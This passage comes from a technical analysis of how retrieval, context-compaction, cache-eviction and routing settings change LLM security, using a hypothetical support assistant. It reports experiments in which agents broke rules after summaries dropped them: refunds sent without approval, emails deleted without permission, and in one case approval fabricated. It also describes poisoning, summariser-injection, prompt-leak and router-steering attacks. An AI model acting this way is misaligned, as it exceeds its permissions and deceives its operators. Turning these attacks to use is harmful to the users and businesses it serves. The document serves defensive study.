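| Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b | – | −0.080 | −0.088 | +0.169 |
| Add a second database | – | – | +0.060 | −0.044 |
| Poison the second database too | – | – | −0.066 | +0.062 |

Each coefficient is an average difference, so the 0.092 means that the 144 configurations with a top-k of 5 retrieved poison 9.2 percentage points more often than the 144 with a top-k of 2. Coefficients for different factors can be added. For example, a second, clean database lowers ASR by 4.4 points, but if the attacker poisons that one too, ASR is 1.8 points higher than with a single poisoned database (−4.4 + 6.2).

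The choice of generator has the largest effect on ASR, at 16.9 points. Switching from keyword to graph retrieval with the same generators changes ASR by nearly as much, 14.3 points.

Every answer is an abstention, a correct answer or a successful attack, so the changes in the three rates must add up to zero. With graph retrieval, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 14.3 points, while abstentions rose by 7.8 points and correct answers by 6.5. More than half of the fall in ASR was therefore offset by refusals to answer. Dense retrieval prevented fewer attacks than graph retrieval but produced more correct answers, so a support team might reasonably prefer it.

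The same arithmetic bounds the effect of top-k on ASR, which the published list leaves out. Raising top-k from 2 to 5 reduces abstentions by 5.4 points, so correct answers and attack successes together must rise by 5.4 points. Neither change was among the five largest listed for its metric, so correct answers rose by at most 6.0 points and ASR by at most 4.4. The change in ASR is therefore between about −0.6 and +4.4 points, well below the 9.2-point rise in exposure. Much of the extra poison that reached the model apparently didn't change the answer. Some of it probably ranked below clean passages.

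Chunk size and overlap made no consistent difference to any metric, probably because each planted passage was a single paragraph, which would usually fit whole into a chunk of 512 or 768 tokens. The range of settings tested was also narrow. OpenAI's default overlap of 400 tokens is four times the largest overlap tested.

#### Interactions

Averaging can hide an *interaction*, where one setting changes the effect of another. In an invented example, raising top-k from 2 to 5 increases ASR from 60 to 75 percent with keyword search, but only from 50 to 53 percent with graph retrieval. The average effect is 9 percentage points, which matches neither system. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 3 − 15 = −12 percentage points.

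Pereira and colleagues fitted a second regression with interactions of up to three factors and averaged the absolute values of the coefficients in each group. The largest average was for question set with retriever (0.155), followed by question set, retriever and top-k (0.134). These are nearly as large as the effect of changing the generator. But the averages don't show the direction of an effect, and averaging absolute values makes random noise look like an effect, so they are better for ranking the interactions than for prediction. The plots are more informative. On HotpotQA, poison got through with every retriever, and nearly every time at the larger values of top-k. Graph retrieval reduced exposure most on MS MARCO.

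If the documents and questions affect ASR this much, Acme can't use the table to estimate its own ASR, because its help pages and tickets don't resemble either question set.

#### Limits of the experiment

Pereira and colleagues tested all 432 configurations on questions from the same 100 pairs. Adding configurations doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how results would differ on other questions, and that uncertainty can be large. Lu and colleagues report an ASR of 88 percent for their attack in one table and 71 percent in another, with the same question set, retriever, generator and top-k. They note that their code did not guarantee the same sample of questions in each run. That 17-point gap is larger than any ASR coefficient in Pereira's table, although Pereira and colleagues removed some of this noise by comparing settings on the same questions.

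*DenialRAG* (2026) compares eight generators, with one planted document per question and the retriever and top-k fixed. On one question set, a blunt injection succeeded 92 percent of the time against GPT-5.2, 54 percent against GPT-5.5 and 34 percent against DeepSeek-V4-flash. A passage that presented the false answer as a recent update succeeded 76 percent of the time against GPT-5.5. The order of the models therefore depends on the attack. The scoring counted any answer that contained the false claim as a success, so it may have included some answers that rejected the claim.

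Pereira and colleagues wrote their planted passages with one recipe, which repeats the question's words. Keyword search ranks passages by matching words, so the recipe may exaggerate the advantage of the other retrievers. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order, with their strongest attack succeeding 72.2 percent of the time with a dense retriever and 48.6 percent with keyword search. Their planted passages also quoted the question, so the recipe can't fully explain why the results differ. They used a different dense retriever and added a reranker, but neither study isolates the cause.

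The experiment also covers only question answering. Pereira and colleagues measured something close to an assistant stating a false refund policy, but they didn't test the tools and permissions an assistant would use to issue the refund.

### Does a larger top-k help the attacker?

Pereira's range of 2 to 5 is low. *SentAttack* (2026) gives 5 to 10 as typical, and OpenAI's two tools allow 10 and 20 by default. The studies disagree about values above 5.

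Raising top-k gives planted passages more chances to be retrieved, but once all of them have been retrieved, the remaining slots go to clean passages. An attacker who has planted five passages can fill the whole context when top-k is 5, but at most a quarter of it when top-k is 20.

Yang and colleagues planted five passages per question, varied top-k from 1 to 10 with a reranker in place, and found that a larger top-k can either help or hurt an attack. The success rate of their strongest attack on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, rose from 61.0 percent at a top-k of 1 to 74.6 percent at 4, then fell to 59.8 percent at 10. The rate for a weaker version of the attack on MS MARCO rose from 20.0 percent at 1 to 44.2 percent at 10, with no fall at the end. The difference probably comes from how high the planted passages rank. High-ranking ones are included even at a small top-k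 and are diluted as it grows, while lower-ranked ones need a larger top-k to be included at all.

Lu and colleagues went much further, testing top-k values of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 with three attacks that plant a single document per question. As top-k increased, the attack success rate changed differently for each attack. But their indexes were tiny. The one for Natural Questions held at most 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, so a top-k of 100 retrieved nearly half the index. They also ran each setting only once and warn that very long contexts may have been cut off. Their results are stronger evidence that the effect of top-k depends on the attack than that any particular value is safe.

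The paper's main comparison shows that an attack can get its planted document ranked first more often than another attack and still succeed less often. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, an older attack's document ranked first 90 percent of the time, but the attack succeeded 32 percent of the time. The paper's own attack ranked first 47 percent of the time and succeeded 88 percent of the time.

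Changing top-k can also break a defence. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector with thresholds set for five passages. It wrongly flagged 13 percent of harmless cases with five passages, 58 percent with 10 and 85 percent with 20. A team that raised top-k to get better answers might switch the detector off because of the false alarms.

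I don't expect a general rule about top-k to hold across different attacks. Pereira's result supports little more than caution about raising top-k from 2 to 5.

### Chunking and reranking once attackers adapt

Chunking had a large effect in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used chunks of 128 to 512 characters. The largest of these is about a quarter the size of Pereira's smallest chunk. Three older attacks succeeded 84 to 96 percent of the time against a plain retriever, but 12 to 37 percent of the time with chunking and a reranker added.

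To measure what chunking contributed, Nie and colleagues divided the similarity score of a planted document's best chunk by that of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio was about 0.3 for each of the older attacks, so even the best chunk had lost most of its similarity to the question. This helps explain why Pereira and colleagues, whose chunks were large enough to leave the planted text intact, saw no effect.

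Nie and colleagues then built an attack in which each piece makes sense on its own and scores well with a reranker. It succeeded roughly 89 to 96 percent of the time, with or without the extra stages. Smaller chunks still helped a little, lowering the success rate from around 90 percent at 512 characters to the low 80s at 128. Embedding the whole document before splitting it, so that each chunk's vector reflects the surrounding text, lowered the rate at 128 characters to the low 70s.

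Yang and colleagues tested the reranker without varying the chunks. The table compares the most successful attack in each situation, with the same generator throughout and the same reranker wherever there is one.

| Question set | No reranker, any attack | Reranker, older attacks only | Reranker, any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 91.8% | 34.8% | 72.2% |
| MS MARCO | 88.4% | 25.2% | 53.0% |
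| HotpotQA | 91.8% | 35.0% | 73.2% |

A team that tested only the older attacks would conclude that the reranker had cut the risk by well over half. Against attacks designed for rerankers, the reduction is between 19 and 35 points. That is useful, but these attacks still work more than half the time, which is too often to consider them under control.

One version of the new attack needed no access to the system and had a 63.0 percent success rate on Natural Questions. The stronger version used a copy of the reranker to choose spelling changes to about 1 percent of the characters. Changes chosen with one reranker also worked on another, with the success rate on HotpotQA falling only from 72.8 to 65.8 percent. Hiding which reranker a system uses is therefore unlikely to help much.

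The two studies disagree about how much protection remains. In Nie's experiments, the adapted attack worked as well with the reranker as without it, while Yang and colleagues found a clear reduction. Yang's reranker had extra training on harmless examples from the same question set, and the researchers appended the question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage of a planted passage that quotes it. Nie and colleagues describe no such step. This could explain the difference, though nobody has tested it. A team that installs a standard reranker may not get Yang's results.

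When Yang's retriever fetched 100 candidates instead of 40, the no-access version of the attack had a success rate of 63.0 percent on Natural Questions, down from 76.4 percent, because the planted passages had more competition. Raising top-k, by contrast, sometimes helped the attacker. A test record that lists only "retrieved 100 passages" doesn't show whether 100 was the number of candidates or top-k.

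Graph retrieval has the same weakness as reranking. *KEPo* (2026) explains that ordinary planted passages do badly against it because they form isolated clusters in the graph that rank low. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) confirms that graphs weaken existing attacks, but shows that an attacker who exploits the graph's links can target several questions with the same text. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), an attack that distorted the graph by changing a few words in the source documents succeeded more than 93 percent of the time. Pereira's planted passages were not designed for graphs, so the 14.3-point advantage of graph retrieval may shrink or disappear against an attacker who knows the application uses a graph.

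## Experiments on shortening the context

Retrieval settings affect which text enters the context window, and other settings affect which text is removed once a session grows long. The removed text can include rules the assistant is supposed to follow.

### Truncation, compaction and cache eviction

*Truncation* deletes part of the session and leaves the rest unchanged. The simplest version keeps the latest messages and deletes the older ones. An application can also delete only bulky material. Anthropic's *Context editing* documentation describes an option that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text once the context passes a threshold. The placeholder indicates that a result is missing but not what it contained. If Acme's assistant had fetched the refund policy with a tool call early in the session, this option could clear the policy.

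Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, has four main settings:

- The *trigger threshold* is the amount of text at which compaction starts. For Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS's *Compaction* documentation gives a default of 150,000 tokens. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives 90 percent of the context window for its own agents.
- The *summariser* is the model that writes the summary. It is often the same model that does the task, but a team can use a cheaper one.
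- The *prompt* tells the summariser what to include. On Bedrock, a team's own prompt completely replaces the default one.
- The *length budget* limits how long the summary can be.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex use these settings. When the token count crosses the threshold, the agent sends the whole history to the summariser and replaces it with the summary. The next compaction starts from text that includes this summary, so a rule the summary omits is lost unless someone states it again. Agents often keep the full transcript in storage, but going back to it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes, and the agent would have to do this for every request.

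*KV-cache eviction* happens inside the model server, where the KV cache holds two vectors, a key and a value, for each token. To produce the next token, the model compares a query vector with the stored keys and uses the results as weights to average the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *d* is the length of a key vector. If the server deletes a token's key and value to save memory, the model can no longer use that token directly. An *eviction policy* is the rule for choosing which tokens to delete. One policy keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, and another keeps the tokens that have received the most attention.

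Eviction doesn't change the text the application sends, so Acme's logs would contain a complete system prompt even if the server had discarded half of it. Tirmazi and colleagues note that most application developers can't control eviction.

### How a rule disappears while the task survives

Suppose Acme keeps its refund rules in the assistant's memory and hasn't enforced them in ordinary code. A rule could disappear like this:

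1. At the start of a session, the application loads a note into the conversation: refunds above $50 need a supervisor's approval.
2. A customer asks for an $80 refund. The assistant reads the note and asks for approval.
3. While it waits, the assistant reads invoices, old tickets and payment records, until the session crosses the trigger threshold.
4. The summariser writes that the customer paid twice in March, that the second payment of $80 is a confirmed duplicate, and that the next step is to refund it. The summary doesn't mention approval.
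5. The customer asks again. The assistant now has a confirmed duplicate payment and a refund tool, so it sends the money.

The summary in step 4 is good by the usual standard, because the assistant can finish the job from it. But the summariser has to choose what to keep before the next request arrives, and a prohibition matters only if someone later asks for the prohibited thing.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measures the resulting harm as a difference between two violation rates:

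$$\Delta = v(M,[C(H);r]) - v(M,[H;r])$$

*H* is the history, including the rule. *C*(*H*) is the compacted version, *r* is a request that the rule prohibits, and *v* is the probability that model *M* carries it out. The model and the request are the same in both terms, so any difference comes from the compaction.

### Whether the model then breaks the rule

Chen tested seven models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In each session the model received a rule, did a long stretch of harmless work, and then got a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Ordinary software checked the final tool call for the prohibited effect, such as an email to an address outside the company, so these results don't depend on an LLM judge.

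With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models did so in 30 percent of sessions. The rate was 0 percent for GLM-5.1, 4 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 59 percent for both DeepSeek and Kimi-K2.5. The two pooled rates, 0 and 30 percent, each come from 189 sessions, because the experiment's 1,323 sessions covered seven conditions. In a second run with five of the models and twice as many repetitions, the increase after compaction was 37 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 43.

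Chen also ran sessions in which nobody stated a rule, and the models took the "prohibited" action in 47 percent of them. DeepSeek took it in 37 percent (10 of 27), compared with 59 percent (16 of 27) after compaction. Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but a difference of six sessions could easily be due to chance.

For five of the models, an LLM judge checked whether each summary still contained the rule. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38 percent of the 315 where it didn't. This is only a correlation, since the tasks and models that lose rules might also be the ones most prone to violations. Chen then edited the summaries for GLM-5.1 by hand. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary lacked it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary. This is much better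 evidence that the missing rule causes the violations.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Lost in Context Compaction*, prompted by a reported inbox deletion in February 2026. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100.

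The 100 sessions continue only 20 histories, each with five wordings of "keep going", so the effective sample is smaller than 100. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, or 37 percent, close to Chen's 38 percent. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those 13, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it.

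Keeping the rule in the context is therefore not always enough. The inbox experiment also had no sessions that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so the length of the session or the way the summary described the task may have caused some of the deletions.

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 standing instructions, such as drafting emails without sending them, in histories of about 100,000 tokens. They mainly measured behaviour with a multiple-choice question that had one answer that followed the instruction and one that broke it. This is a poor measure of how an agent behaves at work, because a model unaffected by the instruction will still pick the right answer about half the time. For six of the instructions, they therefore also let the model respond freely and use tools. The table gives the share of responses that followed the instruction.

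| Test format | No instruction | Instruction in full history | After compaction | Instruction repeated after the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 43.3% | 66.0% | 49.3% | 97.0% |
| Free response with tools | 27.8% | 73.4% | 31.8% | 99.7% |

Compaction lowered instruction-following by 17 points in the multiple-choice test and 42 points in the free-response test. The free-response figure leaves out responses that the judge couldn't classify, but even if all of them counted against the finding, the drop would be 21 points. The multiple-choice format seems to have understated the problem. The second column also shows that this model ignored the instruction about a quarter of the time when nothing was removed, so a long history makes a model less likely to follow a rule even without compaction.

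### What affects whether a rule survives

Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which is the main reason not to treat 30 percent as an estimate for real products. In a separate test with a 300-word limit, the summaries kept 88 percent of the rules and the violation rate was 7 percent. With a 15-word limit, they kept 23 percent and the violation rate was 28 percent, close to the headline result. The histories were also short. Chen's uncompressed comparison was 5,900 tokens, while automatic compaction of a Claude session on Bedrock can't start below 50,000.

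Longer histories don't necessarily get longer summaries. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the prompts set no word limit, and the language models typically condensed 100,000 tokens to between 350 and 860. When the researchers shortened the history to 10,000 tokens, the summaries stayed about the same length and kept far more of the instructions. In the tool-use scenario, the best open-weight setup kept about 90 percent of the instructions at 10,000 tokens and 36 percent at 100,000.

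On average, the compactors in this study kept 17 percent of the instructions. That average covers results from 0 to 98 percent, and it includes two methods that don't use a summarising model and kept almost nothing. The summariser and the prompt made a large difference, as the shares of surviving instructions show:

| Summariser | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
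| gpt-oss-120b | Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Pi, the prompt used by the open-source agent OpenClaw, has a heading for constraints and preferences. With GPT-5.4-mini, switching to Pi raised the share from 26 to 98 percent in the research scenario but lowered it from 28 to 7 percent in chat. These opposite effects would have been hard to guess from reading the prompts. The GPT-5.4-mini histories were about twice as long as the other model's, so the two models aren't directly comparable.

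The chat results may be too pessimistic. The researchers built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as finished, even though it began with "For the rest of this session". But the best result on 126 instructions that occurred naturally in coding projects was also low, at 28.6 percent.

A team can also change who writes the summary. Chen had three models summarise for one another, with 15 sessions for each combination:

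| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in 7 percent of sessions when it worked from its own summary and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the violation rate depends on the summariser and not on the acting model. This goes a bit too far, because the rate varies with both. It ranges from 9 to 60 percent across summarisers when averaged over acting models, and from 29 to 55 percent across acting models when averaged over summarisers. If Acme tests its assistant and later switches to a cheaper summariser, the old result may no longer hold, even though the model that talks to customers is the same.

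A rule's place in the conversation also matters. Chen put the same rules in different places before compaction. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for a user's instruction, 45 for a memory entry and 33 for a tool result. It didn't rise for a rule in the system message, because the software didn't compact that message. This protection depends on the framework and covers only rules that the operator puts in the system message. The refund rule in Acme's example was a memory entry, so it didn't have this protection.

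Some tests used components from real frameworks, with 20 sessions each. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95 percent of sessions and GLM in 70 percent. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke it in every session. These tests show that the fault isn't limited to Chen's own software, but they used Chen's scenarios.

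#### Which rules get lost

Chen's tasks included five organisational rules, such as a $100 spending limit, and four general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the organisational rules and by 6 for the safety norms. Models have learned in training to refuse many requests that violate the safety norms, so they often refuse with or without a written rule, but they don't learn a particular company's spending limit in training. The smaller increase therefore doesn't mean that summaries preserve safety norms better. A safety benchmark of general norms would probably miss the problem.

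In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found 269 user constraints in 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. The next summary kept 81 percent of them (about 75 percent according to a second LLM judge). Summaries lost only 6 percent of the constraints that described a feature to build, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of limits on what the agent could change.

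These are probably the best figures for coding agents on how often a real product loses a rule. Retention was much higher than Wang and colleagues' 17 percent, partly because over a third of the constraints described features, which the agent needs in the summary to continue the job. Refund limits are more like the categories that lost over a third of their constraints.

### Why capability tests miss the loss

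Salle and colleagues also tested agents on three long benchmarks that involved reproducing research papers, rebuilding software and training small models. They varied the trigger threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at the lowest threshold on the research papers, but not on the software tasks. Its score on the papers was 0.38 at that threshold, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

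The software benchmark had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary lost about one of the three, and the tenth lost about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73, even though the models were told in the summarising prompt to include constraints that should persist.

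Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules exist only in the conversation. Acme could make the same mistake by checking only that its assistant still resolves billing complaints after compaction. The assistant might resolve them faster without the approval rule.

The same study leaves it unclear whether agents break a rule more often after a summary drops it. After excluding runs that had broken a rule before their first compaction, Salle and colleagues found that agents broke rules the summary had dropped in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent) and rules it had kept in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 percent), a difference that could be due to chance. In the real coding sessions, agents broke dropped rules in 7 of 24 cases and kept ones in 26 of 137, again too few cases to tell. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule had done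 so before any compaction.

This looks inconsistent with Chen's 38 percent, but the two studies measure different things. The probability that a lost rule leads to a violation is roughly a product:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{lost}) \times P(\text{asked} \mid \text{lost}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{lost, asked})$$

Chen made the prohibited request in every session, so the middle factor was 1. It is small for an agent rebuilding a file manager, which may never have a reason to break the rule it has lost.

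Suppose Acme's summaries lose the approval rule 20 percent of the time, and the assistant then complies with 38 percent of requests for large refunds. If 1 percent of customers in long sessions ask for one, the violation rate is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.38, or less than 1 in 1,000. A fraudster always asks for one, so the rate for fraudsters is 0.2 × 0.38, or 7.6 percent per attempt.

### Attacks on the summariser

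An attacker may also be able to raise the first factor. The summariser reads everything in the history, including documents and tool results, so a poisoned ticket can contain an instruction to leave a rule out of the summary. Chen tested a fixed instruction of this kind, and also a large volume of text that used up the summary's word budget. Pooled over seven models, the violation rates were 28 percent with the instruction and 26 percent with the added text, no higher than the 30 percent without an attacker.

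Chen tried several wordings on three models, and the attack worked better when the wording was chosen for each model. Claude completely ignored the fixed instruction but broke the rule in 65 percent of sessions when told that policy notes had to be removed to stay within the budget. With the wordings chosen for them, GLM broke it in 85 percent and DeepSeek in 100 percent. These rates should be compared with the 40, 40 and 85 percent produced by a bulky document that contained no instruction. Picking the best wording after seeing the results also inflates them somewhat. Still, an attacker can do the same, and a team that tried only the fixed wording would have judged Claude safe from this attack.

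Marking outside text as untrusted, a common defence against prompt injection, didn't help, because it can't restore a rule that is no longer in the context. With no attack, the violation rate was 43 percent with the marking and 40 percent without it. Under the fixed injection, the rates were 45 and 42 percent.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

An application can avoid this problem by not summarising the rules. In what Chen calls *constraint pinning*, the application stores the rules separately, inserts them word for word after each compaction, and checks that they are present. Pinning reduced violations to 0 percent for all seven models, with or without the fixed attacks. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens. Pinning also didn't make the models too cautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

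Pinning failed when recent, unsummarised text included a fake operator message announcing a policy update that replaced the pinned rules. Violations rose to 17 percent, and adding a statement that conversation text couldn't override the rules reduced them only to 10 percent. The model receives real and fake operator messages as the same kind of text, and Chen argues that a full solution needs a separate channel that attackers can't write to. A check in ordinary code would be enough to enforce a refund limit.

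Wang and colleagues automated the task of identifying which rules to pin with an *extractor*, a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting instruction into a list. The summariser stays unchanged, and the application adds the list after the summary. The extractor kept 90 to 95 percent of the instructions, and the model then followed them 93 to 96 percent of the time in the multiple-choice test, up from about 54 percent. Asking the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction was less effective. In the chat scenario, this raised the share of instructions that survived from 1 percent to 25 percent with one model and from 3 percent to 38 percent with another.

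The extractor reads only user messages. This keeps instructions in poisoned tickets off the list, but it would also leave out Acme's refund rule, which came from memory. Customers' messages are user messages, so their instructions would go on the list too. One of the 15 test instructions is to stop asking for confirmation before making changes, and an extractor that works as intended will preserve it for the rest of the session. Acme would need to keep customers' preferences separate from its own rules and make sure that the preferences can't loosen the rules.

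A long list of rules may eventually not fit in the context. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) recommends that the software then refuse to proceed, instead of shortening the list without notice. An assistant that stops annoys customers, but Acme will at least find out about the problem.

### Cache eviction and leaked system prompts

A rule in a preserved system message is safe from compaction, but not necessarily from cache eviction. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025), Chen, Geh and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested system prompts with two parts, a task instruction and a defence that told the model not to reveal its instructions. They compressed the system prompt's stored keys and values with five eviction policies, then asked the model to repeat its instructions. They scored leakage by how much of the task instruction's text appeared in the reply.

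With little compression, the models mostly refused. As the server deleted more tokens, the models began to ignore the defence and leaked more. At very high compression, leakage fell again because the models had lost the text they would have revealed. A tester who tried only zero and extreme compression could get reassuring results from both and miss the dangerous range in between.

The order of the two parts matters because many policies delete more of one than of the other. The StreamingLLM policy, for example, keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. Suppose the defence is 100 tokens long, the task instruction is 300, and the server has room for 200. If the defence comes first, the server keeps 4 tokens of the defence and 196 of the task instruction. If the defence comes last, the server keeps all 100 tokens of the defence and 100 of the task instruction.

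The experiments partly followed this pattern. With the defence first, the models kept doing the task well but leaked the prompt, while putting it last made them get worse at the task much sooner. But not every policy favours the later text. The TOVA policy tended to keep the defence in either position, so putting the most important rule last isn't a reliable fix.

Chen and colleagues tried two changes. One was a list of tokens in the defence that the server must never delete. The other, *fair eviction*, makes the server keep the same fraction of each part:

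$$\frac{b_X}{n_X}=\frac{b_Y}{n_Y}$$

Here $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the original lengths of the two parts, and $b_X$ and $b_Y$ are the numbers of tokens kept. In the example, the server would keep 50 tokens of the defence and 150 of the task instruction. Both changes helped a lot with StreamingLLM but only a little with some other policies.

Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B are small, old models, and the researchers compressed only the system prompt, before generation began. A server that deletes tokens during a long session might behave differently. The results are good evidence that eviction can cause a leak, but we can infer little from them about how often current products have this problem.

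Later work supports parts of the finding. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that compression with SnapKV, one of the five policies, raised jailbreak success from 44.0 to 50.6 percent in one test and from 29.9 to 63.2 percent in another. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) covers 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters. It finds that refusals break down at a different level of compression for each model, and that the usual measure of text quality doesn't signal the breakdown. That study isn't a replication, because it rounded the stored numbers instead of deleting tokens, but it suggests that cache compression can weaken refusals in larger models too. Neither paper repeats the leakage test on a large current model.

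The most practical findings are about which parts of the prompt the server should keep. In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026), all the eviction policies tested produced almost useless answers under heavy compression because they had deleted system instructions and the markers between parts of the prompt. Reserving space for the beginning and end of the prompt restored much of the quality. *Random Attention* (2026) found that a server that kept the whole prompt and deleted other tokens at random matched the best policies across four models and six tasks. These experiments measured answer quality, not leakage, but never deleting any of the system prompt would remove the cause of the leak that Chen and colleagues found and would use only a little more memory.

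## Experiments on model routing and serving settings

In the experiments described so far, settings changed the text that a model received. A router changes which model receives the text, and serving settings change how a server computes an answer from the model's weights.

### How a router picks a model

Most routing experiments use two models, a strong, expensive one ($M_s$) and a weak, cheap one ($M_w$). Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, describe the choice between them as

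$$R(x) = \begin{cases} M_w & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \\ M_s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*S* scores how much the request *x* seems to need the strong model. The team sets the threshold τ, usually to control costs.

Researchers have mostly studied four open-source routers, which compute *S* in different ways. The first looks up similar past questions and checks which model's answers people preferred. The second, matrix factorisation, learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with the question's embedding. The third is a small text classifier called BERT, and the fourth is a Llama 3 8B model trained to rate how well the weak model would do. All four were trained on comparisons of answer quality, which doesn't specifically teach them to send dangerous requests to the safer model.

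The same threshold can send very different shares of requests to the strong model when the traffic changes. Shafran and colleagues wanted half of all requests to go to the strong model, but a threshold set on general chat questions sent it about 98 percent of maths and multiple-choice questions. If Acme sets its threshold on billing questions and later adds technical support, its routing may change without anyone editing the router.

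*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists routers that also use the state of the servers, including queue lengths, cache usage and recent delays. The same message could therefore reach different models at noon and at midnight. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router for GPT-5 in ChatGPT used the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and the user's stated intent. Using stated intent gives users some control over the route by design.

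### What fallback rules do

A *fallback rule* determines what happens when the chosen model is busy or returns an error. OpenRouter, which gives applications access to many companies' models, by default tries another host for the same model if the first host fails or reaches its rate limit. A team can also list other models to try. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error can then move the request to the next model, including an error caused by the request's length or a moderation filter.

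Users can cause some of these errors on purpose. A customer can reach the second model by pasting in more text than the first model's context window can hold. If the first model's filter rejects a request, the request also goes to another model, which Acme may have chosen because it was cheap and rarely busy. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* treats content-policy and context-length fallbacks as separate types, so a team using that software could keep a fallback for outages without sending rejected requests to another model.

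Usage limits can also change which model responds. In mid-2026, OpenAI switched ChatGPT Plus and Go users to a mini model after they sent 160 GPT-5.5 messages in three hours.

AI developers also use fallbacks as safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks. When safety checks block a request to Claude Fable, Anthropic may rerun it on an Opus model. These checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

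Suppose Acme runs its assistant on Fable with this fallback turned on. A poisoned ticket could combine an injection written for Opus with text that looks like a request for attack code, which would move the conversation to Opus. A test of Fable alone would miss this attack. Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of it, but Acme could easily try it.

Testers can also miss the switch to another model when they run tests through a third-party cloud. *Fallbacks*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, says the tool's fallback setting works only with Anthropic's own API and is ignored on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A tester using one of those clouds could record a refusal where a real user would get an answer from another model.

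### Why the average hides the risk

Suppose an attack succeeds 2 percent of the time on Acme's main model and 40 percent of the time on a cheaper one, and the router sends 10 percent of traffic to the cheaper one. The average attack success rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.058$$

or 5.8 percent. An attacker who can always steer the request to the cheaper model succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the attacker can divert only half of the requests that would have gone to the main model, the cheaper one gets 55 percent of the attacks, and the success rate is 22.9 percent.

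The average can mislead even if nobody manipulates the router, because it is accurate only if the router sends attacks to each model in the same proportions as ordinary traffic. If the router classifies attacks as easy and sends 96 percent of them to the cheaper model, the attack success rate is 38.5 percent, even though that model handles only 10 percent of all traffic.

### Routers that send harmful requests to the weaker model

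*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested routers on 50 harmful requests and recorded how many went to the stronger model. The matrix-factorisation router sent 4 percent to the stronger model and the other 96 percent to the weaker one. The BERT router sent 8 percent to the stronger model, and the Llama-based router sent 48 percent. Random routing would have sent it about half.

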